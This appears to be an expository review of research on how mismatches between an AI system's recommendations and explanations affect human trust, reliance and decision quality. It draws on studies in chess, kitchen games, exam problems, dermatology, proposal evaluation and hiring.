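# When an AI system's explanations and recommendations do not match: effects on human trust and reliance

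## Recommendations, explanations, trust and reliance

AI advice is guidance from a computer system to a person who makes the final decision. In the usual arrangement, the system makes a recommendation about a single case, sometimes with an explanation, and the person decides using both and whatever else they know. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this AI-advised decision making. Radiologists work this way with software that flags abnormalities in scans, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs. The explanation does not always match the recommendation, which is easy to overlook because the two tend to arrive together. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how such mismatches affect people's trust, their behaviour and the quality of their decisions.

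Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, use an everyday example: a parent asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time with the children. The reply could take any of these forms:

- A recommendation alone: turn the promotion down.
- Reasons alone: the new job would take most of your evenings, and those evenings matter more to your family than the extra pay.
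- A matching pair: those same reasons, and then the advice to turn the promotion down.
- A conflicting pair: those same reasons, and then the advice to take the promotion.

A parent who receives only a recommendation can accept or reject it, while one who receives only an explanation has to draw their own conclusion. When the recommendation and explanation conflict, the parent has to work out which to believe, assuming they notice the conflict at all.

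### Recommendation, explanation, rationale and evidence

A recommendation is the option, answer or verdict that the system presents for the user to adopt. It may be an action, a chess move, a diagnosis, or a label such as "inaccurate" on a sentence that someone is fact-checking.

"Explanation" is harder to define. In explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, it often means an account of how the system arrived at its output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The broad sense suits advice better because it covers what chatbots show by default, such as a few background facts under a factual answer or worked steps under a mathematical one.

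A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language that gives reasons for an action without exposing the system's inner workings. The idea comes from *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), which used a program that played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The researchers recorded human players explaining their moves aloud, then trained a neural network to produce similar sentences for the program's moves. In one such sentence, the reason given for a step to the right is that there are cars to the left and in front. A human player might have given the same reason at that point in the game, but it may not be how the program chose the move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some accuracy about the program in return for speed and readability. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*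 (Das and Chernova, 2020) compared rationales in chess with hints, which highlighted the recommended move on the board without giving reasons.

Evidence is source material that users can inspect for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant with layered output: search results, word-for-word quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, judgments of whether the claims are accurate, and a confidence score. Evidence-only assistance includes just the search results and quotations. The parent with the job offer, for example, might see the passages of the contract on travel and evening calls, with no comment. The user does the judging, but this assistance is not quite neutral because the system still picks the quotations, and a genuine quotation can be irrelevant or come from a bad source.

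### Why an answer is right, and why the system gave it

An explanation can answer two different questions. One is why the recommendation is correct. The other is why the system produced it.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone does it. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she then gave a speech about child obesity, she would be giving a good reason for the tax but misleading people about why she introduced it.

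AI explanations also differ in whether they let the user check the answer. Fok and Weld describe a system that reports whether a maze has a way through and highlights the path. The user can confirm the answer by tracing the path, regardless of how the program found it. Another system might label a product review as positive and highlight the words that most influenced the label. Those highlights give the user information about the program, but they don't establish whether the review is positive.

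A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the system's output. An observer cannot simply look inside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to check this. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore propose a test based on prediction. Reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers in similar cases. In their example, the model gives opposite answers for two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so an explanation that omits it is unfaithful, even if its medical reasoning is sound. The test is indirect, since an explanation could also improve predictions by naming something that only correlates with the real cause, but experimenters can score the results.

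What users need from an explanation depends on what they are deciding. Someone solving a single maze needs only a correct answer, and Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. A faithful explanation of how the system reached its recommendation is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the system will handle the next patient sensibly.

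### Five kinds of mismatch

A mismatch occurs when an explanation and a recommendation do not go together. In the simplest case, one is missing, so the user gets a recommendation without reasons, or reasons or evidence without a recommendation. Designers can leave one out on purpose, as with chess hints and evidence-only assistance, so such a mismatch is not necessarily a fault.

Another kind of mismatch is contradiction. Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true at the same time. For example, worked steps that arrive at 42 contradict a final answer of 48. Contradictions are harder to identify in advice about what to do, because one value can support opposite choices. Caring for one's children is a reason to stay at home in the evenings, but Park and colleagues point out that it can also be a reason to take the promotion, since the extra income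 would support the family. So "family comes first" followed by "take the promotion" is a contradiction only when the stated reasons, taken at face value, favour the other option, as they do in the conflicting reply above.

The explanation can also be wrong while the recommendation is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, noted that earlier research had concentrated on incorrect advice and that few studies allowed for wrong explanations of correct advice. For example, an app might correctly name the bird in a photograph but refer to a red crown that the species does not have. A user who knows birds may reject the correct answer because of this mistake, while one who does not may accept the answer and learn something false. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, use "imperfect XAI" (XAI is short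 for explainable AI) to mean explanation techniques that can produce explanations that do not match the system's answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

An explanation may also not give the real basis of the recommendation. Suppose the model in the heart example cites the patient's chest pain and ECG, but the patient's age tipped the answer. Both cited facts could be true and medically relevant, and the recommendation could be right, so the user would notice nothing wrong. The problem becomes visible only by comparison with the second patient, and a user who asks one question and gets one reply has no second case to compare.

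Finally, the reasons may conflict with the user's values. Park and colleagues distinguish decision alignment (whether the system recommends the option that the user's values favour) from reason alignment (whether its stated reasons fit those values). A parent who puts family first might agree with a recommendation to turn the promotion down but dislike the stated reason, that it keeps them free for a bigger offer later. The reply can be true, complete and faithful, and a more ambitious colleague might find the same reason sensible. The reverse also happens, when a user shares the reasons but rejects the recommendation.

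These kinds can overlap. The explanation is incorrect because the bird does not have a red crown, and the app may also not have used that feature to identify the bird.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's answer. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust roughly as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Park and colleagues describe it as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which Lee and See would class as an intention, one step closer to action. On either definition, trust comes before the act, and researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire.

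Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape attitudes towards it, including trust, that these attitudes shape intentions, and that intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. People may therefore trust a system without relying on it. An operator may intend to use an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, since someone who trusts the system may trust their own judgment more. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. A rise in trust questionnaire scores is therefore weak evidence that anyone will behave differently.

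More trust is not always better. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability. For example, some paper-mill operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

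Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, because calibration on average is not enough. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the questions it gets and 50% of the time on the rest, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. A user who trusts every answer as if it were 80% likely to be right is well calibrated on average, but trusts the system too much on the hard questions and too little on the easy ones. Calibrated trust in advice therefore has to rise and fall with how likely the particular recommendation is to be right.

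Lee and See also give a reason to expect mismatches to affect trust. People judge a system by its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and use what they believe about one to infer the others. An explanation mostly informs beliefs about process, while a record of right and wrong recommendations informs beliefs about performance. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these beliefs do not fit together. They base this prediction partly on research about managers whose actions did not match the intentions they conveyed, so it extends findings about people to machines.

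### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones, which requires the user to tell them apart. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a reader responds like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
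|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The reader under-relied 8 times and over-relied 12 times. They accepted 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not very well.

The agreement rate alone does not show how often the reader over-relied on the system by accepting wrong recommendations. The reader accepted 84 of 100 recommendations, which looks like nearly perfect calibration when the system is right 80% of the time. But a much sharper reader who accepted all 80 right recommendations and only 4 wrong ones would have the same agreement rate, as would a reader who accepted 64 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones.

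Overall accuracy can also be misleading. The reader in the table responded appropriately 80 times, accepting 72 right recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would also score 80.

Agreement also does not show which answers the advice changed, as Raees and Papangelis point out. If the reader would have given the same answer unaided in 60 of the 72 correct cases, the system can have changed only the other 12. One remedy is to record people's own answers before showing them the advice, as Spitzer and colleagues did with bird photographs. Formal measures of reliance build on such before-and-after records.

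Researchers can count cases of over-reliance, in the strict sense, only when there is a known correct answer. There may be no single correct answer for a parent weighing up a promotion. Instead of counting over-reliance, Park and colleagues asked people which AI advisers they would consult, which they would let draft a message, and which they would allow to act on their behalf.

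## Recommendations without reasons: the chess experiment

Many chess apps will highlight a strong move on request without explaining why it is strong. Das and Chernova wanted to know whether players would learn more if they also got reasons. Chess suited the question because engines, the programs that calculate moves, play far better than almost any human, so their advice was sound.

### Turning an engine's score into a sentence

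The experiment used Stockfish, an open-source engine. The version they worked with scored positions by adding up more than 100 weighted factors, such as how many legal moves a player has, how much danger the king is in, and whether a pawn can safely reach the far side of the board, where it becomes a queen or another piece. Das and Chernova's Rationale-Generating Algorithm (RGA) turns this score into text:

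1. The engine recommends a move and supplies the score behind it.
2. The algorithm splits the score into its separate factors, each with its weight.
3. If a human expert has supplied extra factors, the algorithm adds them to the list.
4. It sorts the list by weight, largest first.
5. It takes the top few factors and produces a sentence for each, giving a reason for the move if the factor helps the player and a reason against it if the factor hurts.

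The factors come on different scales, so their raw values are not comparable. Das and Chernova measured each factor's average and standard deviation over 120 random positions, then rescaled it:

rescaled value = (value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a pawn on b7, and Black has only a king on g8. The engine recommends moving the pawn to b8 and promoting it to a queen. To use invented numbers, suppose the promotion factor is 2.0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its rescaled value is 3. Mobility is 1.2, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its rescaled value is 0.5. Promotion has the higher rescaled value, so the player reads something like "this move promotes your pawn to a queen". This is true but omits that the move is checkmate.

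The omission arose because the engine's formula had no factor for checkmate. Das and Chernova therefore made a second version, RGA+, with three factors from ordinary chess knowledge: whether the move captures a piece, whether it gives check, and whether it leads to checkmate at once or on the following move. They gave these more weight than the engine's own factors, so in the example RGA+ would put the checkmate first. If a player proposed a move that ranked in the bottom third of those available, the system also gave a reason not to play it.

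The reasons come from the engine's own scoring, but they may not be why it chose the move, because engines also search through possible continuations. Press and Golubev (2026) point out in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that a move's value depends on what it makes possible or prevents later. Stockfish now scores positions with a neural network, so RGA could no longer simply split its score into named factors.

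### Sixty players over three days

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess. They removed eight who missed a day or won every game, which left 60 players, randomly assigned to four groups of about 15:

- No help.
- Hints: the best move highlighted on the board.
- RGA: the highlighted move, with reasons from the engine's factors.
- RGA+: the highlighted move, with reasons from the engine's factors and the three added ones.

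On each of three consecutive days, participants played nine short endgames against Stockfish. They always played White and could win each endgame in fewer than five moves with best play. Games stopped after ten moves. Participants received the help assigned to their group only in the middle three games. The first three and last three were tests without help, so the scores on those tests reflect what people could do on their own.

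The main measure was win percentage, which counts a draw or an unfinished game as half a win:

win percentage = 100 × (wins + 0.5 × draws + 0.5 × unfinished games) / all games

A player with two wins, one draw, one unfinished game and two losses would score 50%. A player who shuffled pieces until the move limit in every game would also score 50%, so this measure is lenient for positions that White should always win.

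The researchers also measured move quality. They ranked all N legal moves from worst to best and gave the player's choice, at position k, a score of 100 × (k − 1) / (N − 1). The third-best of 21 moves would score 90. Players also rated from 1 to 5 whether they thought they had improved that day.

The groups won about equally often on the first day and then drew apart, with RGA+ players improving most. In this table, "no difference" means no statistically significant one:

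| Comparison | Win percentage | Move quality | Self-rated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGA+ and no help | RGA+ higher | RGA+ higher | RGA+ higher every day |
| RGA+ and hints | RGA+ higher | No difference | RGA+ higher every day |
| RGA+ and RGA | No difference | No difference | RGA+ higher on days 2 and 3 |
| RGA and hints | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| RGA and no help | No difference | No difference | RGA higher on days 1 and 2 |
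| Hints and no help | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The paper is inconsistent about RGA players' self-ratings. Its table of significance tests shows them rating themselves higher than the unaided group did on the first two days, as reported here, but its text reports no difference.

### Did hints fail because they had no reasons?

Das and Chernova suggest that reasons are important, because players who saw only the best move did not make the gains that RGA+ players made. Their data support this only weakly.

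One problem is that the groups were small. With 15 people in each, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is a lot to expect from three short sessions. Hints may have helped a little without the experiment detecting it.

The direct comparison between RGA+ and hints was mixed. Players with RGA+ won more often than players with hints, but their moves were not significantly better. RGA+ also beat no help while hints did not, but this does not show that RGA+ is better than hints. Suppose unaided players win 40% of the time, players with hints 50% and players with RGA+ 60%, and only gaps of 15 points or more are significant. RGA+ is then significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than hints.

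The fairest test of whether reasons help is to compare RGA with hints, since both groups saw the same highlighted moves and the RGA group also got reasons from the engine's own factors. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. RGA+ did better, but it also told players about captures, checks and mates, which a beginner could easily miss. RGA may well have given beginners the wrong reasons, since "this is checkmate" is arguably the best possible reason for a move. But that would mean that specific information helped these players, not that explanations help in general.

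The experiment also did not address trust or reliance. Das and Chernova measured learning and self-rated progress, and did not report how often players followed the highlighted moves. Every highlighted move was the engine's best, so players could not over-rely on them. No group received reasons without a recommended move, although other experiments suggest that people can learn from explanations alone.

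The closest later test is in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). The researchers taught online players two chess tactics, including the fork, in which a single piece attacks two others at once. When players made a mistake in practice, they saw the best move with no reason, with an empty reason ("This move is the most advantageous") or with a real one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). They then solved puzzles without help and scored more for using fewer moves and less time.

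Average test scores were 0.129 with real reasons, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with empty ones. Real reasons were significantly better than empty ones but not significantly better than none, so this experiment, like the earlier one, was inconclusive about whether reasons teach more than moves alone. These figures come from 70 people, after the researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts, mostly unfinished or brute-forced ones. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

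Das and Chernova also returned to the question, with Kim, in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), this time using advice that was sometimes bad. In the study, 105 people in seven groups of 15 ran a simulated restaurant kitchen. Some got bare instructions such as "Chop the tomato", while others also got the purpose, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal". For some groups, about 15% of the recommendations were poor. People who knew the purpose were just as willing to follow the good recommendations and avoided more of the poor ones, a difference that was significant in one of two games.

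Everyone then played a last game without help. People who had been told the purpose served meals with less delay than those who had received bare instructions of mixed quality. Das and colleagues report that they had no significant advantage over people whose bare instructions had always been good. This second comparison is the equivalent of the one with hints in the chess experiment.

### Tips that worked without reasons

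*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) reports a case where advice worked without reasons, so a lack of reasons may not be why the hints failed. Participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. An algorithm went through earlier players' decisions, estimated how each alternative would have affected the final result, and picked the one-line rule that would have helped most. Players saw the rule with no explanation.

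In the standard game, with 1,317 participants, the tip was that the chef should never plate. By the final round, 35% of people who saw it played perfectly, compared with 24% of those who got no tip. In a harder version, with 1,011 participants, the chef left after two rounds and the tip was "Server should cook twice". In the final round, 19% of people who saw this tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% of everyone else.

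These players could still see the tip as they played, so their scores don't measure unaided skill. But they seem to have learned something beyond the tip. They became more likely to have the server chop once, a part of the best strategy that no tip had mentioned.

The choice of tip mattered. A simpler algorithm, which looked for actions common in perfect play, produced the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice". That is also part of the best strategy, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to the plating coming at the end of the game, when it is too late to improve much.

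So a lack of reasons cannot fully explain the results with the chess hints. A more likely explanation is that a tip is a rule for the whole game, and these players used it over several rounds in the same kitchen. A chess hint applies to one position, and Das and Chernova never repeated a position. To benefit from a hint in the next game, players had to work out the general idea behind the move. A good reason could supply that idea, which may be why people learn from only some explanations.

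Many people also ignored bare tips. Players followed "Server should cook twice" only 24–48% of the time, depending on the round, while 83–88% followed "Server should cook once", a tip from earlier players that was wrong but sounded more sensible. Rejecting the better tip is under-reliance. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri read comments from 247 people who had received the better tip. Many found it counterintuitive or hard to fit into a plan, or dropped it after a bad round. One pointed out that the server needed 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8.

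That objection has a good answer, which players never saw. If the server cooks, the sous-chef is free to plate later. In a follow-up with 60 new players, 65% agreed that the tip felt counterintuitive, and those who felt this more strongly were less inclined to follow it in later rounds. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest explaining tips better but did not test whether this would help.

### Reasons aimed at the learner's likely mistake

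The strongest evidence that people can learn from an AI's reasons comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025). A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one option over a particular alternative. The researchers thought that people often don't learn from ordinary explanations because these list everything in favour of the recommendation and don't address what the person was about to choose.

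The 628 participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates for her. An ordinary explanation describes how pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation begins by noting that many people would choose resistance training, then explains that it may build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility.

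The method resembles RGA, in that it splits a weighted score into factors and puts the important ones into words. But it works on the difference between two options:

difference on each factor = weighted score of the recommended option − weighted score of the likely human choice

Positive differences favour the recommendation and negative ones favour the alternative. The researchers used a model trained on other people's answers to predict what a person would choose, and a language model to write the text.

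Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group was given, and then five more alone. After adjusting for starting level, people who had worked without AI got 32% of the final questions right. Those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, which was not significantly better. Those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47%, significantly better than both other groups. People whose explanations drew the contrast with a randomly chosen exercise got 41%, so guessing the learner's mistake correctly may help, though the difference between 41% and 47% was not significant.

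Contrastive explanations did not make people more careful with bad advice, since people followed the AI 58% of the time when it was wrong, with either kind of explanation. How much people learned was also unrelated to how competent they felt, which is a reason to put little weight on the self-ratings in the chess experiment. The final test came straight after practice, so the gains may not last. No group saw recommendations alone, so Buçinca and colleagues cannot say whether people learn more from ordinary explanations than from no explanations.

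Chess players could benefit from reasons like these, but generating them with software is still difficult. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models describe an engine's plan for a puzzle, including how to answer several possible replies. The descriptions helped players while they were solving the puzzle. Naming only the relevant concepts, such as "fork", usually helped little when language models were the players. The study did not test what people retained.

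Press and Golubev tested whether the ideas in a model's explanation carry over to new positions. A model might attribute an advantage to Black's pawn on d6, which fits the examples it has seen, but the pawn may also be there in similar positions without the advantage. On their 100-point scale, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 when asked directly for general ideas and 29.6 with a method that first collects ideas and checks them against 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players preferred this method's explanations in 60% of comparisons, though with so few judges the true figure could be close to half. Nobody has yet tested whether players learn from these explanations.

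## Recommendations with reasons that support them

An AI system's explanation usually supports its recommendation, as in the matching reply to the parent with the job offer. Matching cases like this are the baseline for judging the effects of a mismatch.

Supporting reasons could help people see whether a recommendation is right. An argument for a wrong answer ought to have a flaw somewhere, and a careful reader might find it. But a fluent argument could also make any recommendation more convincing, including a wrong one. Comparing two acceptance rates separates these effects:

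discrimination = % of right recommendations accepted − % of wrong recommendations accepted

Suppose people who see no reasons accept 80% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. If reasons raise these figures to 90% and 60%, the difference is still 30 points, and the reasons have only made people more compliant. If the figures become 90% and 50%, people are judging the advice better.

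In the best-known early study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Kim and colleagues later found the same with chatbot answers to general-knowledge questions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 had more mixed results.

### Exam problems that people could not check

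Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little to go on except the explanation. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics but were unlikely to be able to solve them. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The five groups, of 25 people each, saw different things:

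- The answer alone.
- The answer and the full reasoning trace, which is the working that the model writes out before it answers.
- The answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show.
- The answer and a supporting explanation. Another model wrote this afterwards, under instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was not.
- The answer and a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

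For one problem about the value of an integral, the reasons in favour worked through the solution, while the reasons against listed mistakes that would have produced a different answer, such as getting a sign wrong.

Palod and colleagues report precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also determine how often people accepted wrong answers:

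wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With reasoning traces, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so people accepted 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 = 55% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for each group gives this table:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
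| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 56% |
| Supporting explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60% |

The paper also lists acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by about a point. In that list, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is 54% both with traces and with the answer alone.

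In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2 at most. Supporting explanations raised acceptance by 14 and 5 points. Both therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they are "persuasive but not informative". If they had only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts. The results for supporting explanations are slightly closer to that pattern.

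The paper's results on "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, are also hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations increased it. False trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these people had no means of telling right answers from wrong ones.

Two-sided explanations made people more cautious than traces did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. This caution helps when acting on a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one.

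All of this is tentative, because each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap of 13 or 14 points between two groups. Acceptance of right answers rose by barely more than that with traces. Acceptance of wrong answers differed by 8 points between traces and two-sided explanations, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The participants' ratings suggest that a confusing trace may have served as a warning to people who could not check the mathematics. Participants said that 57% of the traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when the trace helped, compared with 36% when it did not, and most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. Supporting explanations gave fewer such warnings, since people found 83% of them helpful. However, 44% of the answers that people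 accepted after a helpful trace were also wrong.

Explanations were also less useful to people who knew the subject. Participants who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 62% with two-sided explanations. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 57%. These subgroups are even smaller.

### When it pays to accept more advice

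An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations can still improve their decisions if the AI is right often enough. The clearest figures come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

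In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was correct on 10 of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

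Written explanations had the largest effects in both directions:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Change overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

People with written explanations improved most overall, although wrong advice also did them the most harm, significantly more than it did to people who saw predictions alone. The overall result depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of its predictions that are right, then adding an explanation changes accuracy by:

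p × (extra gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (extra loss when it is wrong)

The explanations add 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points to the gain from right predictions and 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points to the loss from wrong ones. With 10 right predictions out of 12, the net benefit is 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points, which matches the table. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the benefit would disappear if its accuracy fell to about 58%. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong will therefore make such explanations look worse than they would with a more accurate system.

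Xu and colleagues found that the harmful explanations rarely mentioned features that were not in the image, but often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly visible. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma and pointed out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so this would sound convincing to someone who did not know that benign moles can also be asymmetrical. Wrong predictions with written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

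### Rejecting good proposals

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, but an explanation can also change which mistakes people make. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real entries to a health equity competition. An early version of the paper, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the 228 evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the AI as GPT-4. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions to advance or reject 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's verdict, and others saw the verdict with a written rationale.

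In the 2025 paper, evaluators in both AI groups made better decisions than those without AI. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more than those who saw verdicts alone, but their decisions were no better. Lane and colleagues link the extra compliance to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the judging criteria. Evaluators may have used a rationale's coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether the verdict was sound.

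A 2026 version of the paper is less favourable to rationales. It concludes that bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with rationales did not, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers say that evaluators overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes because they accepted the rationales instead of checking the proposals themselves.

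*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the technology firm Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked unaided. It adds that rationales also led evaluators to advance fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. If so, the rationales mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another. That is a bad trade for a competition seeking unusual ideas, because later rounds can remove a weak proposal but cannot bring back a rejected one. It might suit a fraud department, where missing a suspicious case costs more than investigating an innocent one.

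Correctness here means agreement with a few experts who judged the projects at an early stage. Nobody knows how many of the rejected projects would have succeeded, and experts can be wrong about unconventional ideas.

In a more controlled experiment, reliance also rose but decisions did not improve. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, gave a prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

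People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. More forceful language did not increase reliance further, and extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. One would expect this pattern from explanations that only persuade. It occurred even with a neutral style, so toning down the language may not be enough to prevent it.

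### When the person knows something the AI does not

Even sound reasoning can lead to a bad recommendation if the AI lacks an important fact. The parent may know that the new manager is hard to work for, or that a child is about to change schools. If the chatbot doesn't know this, the parent would need to account for it when weighing the recommendation.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, recreated this situation with an invented hiring task. The 752 participants used ratings for education, experience and personality fit to decide whether to hire candidates. The formula for the correct decision weighted these ratings 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively, so personality fit mattered most. Participants and the AI could learn the pattern from ten past decisions.

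For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only the two ratings the AI had, education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a short or a long version of its reasoning.

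| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups sensibly agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating. But people who could see its reasoning agreed with it about 4 points more often than those who could not, even though they knew the AI was missing the most important fact. They had also already committed to their own answer, so they were not simply using the AI to avoid thinking about the question. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

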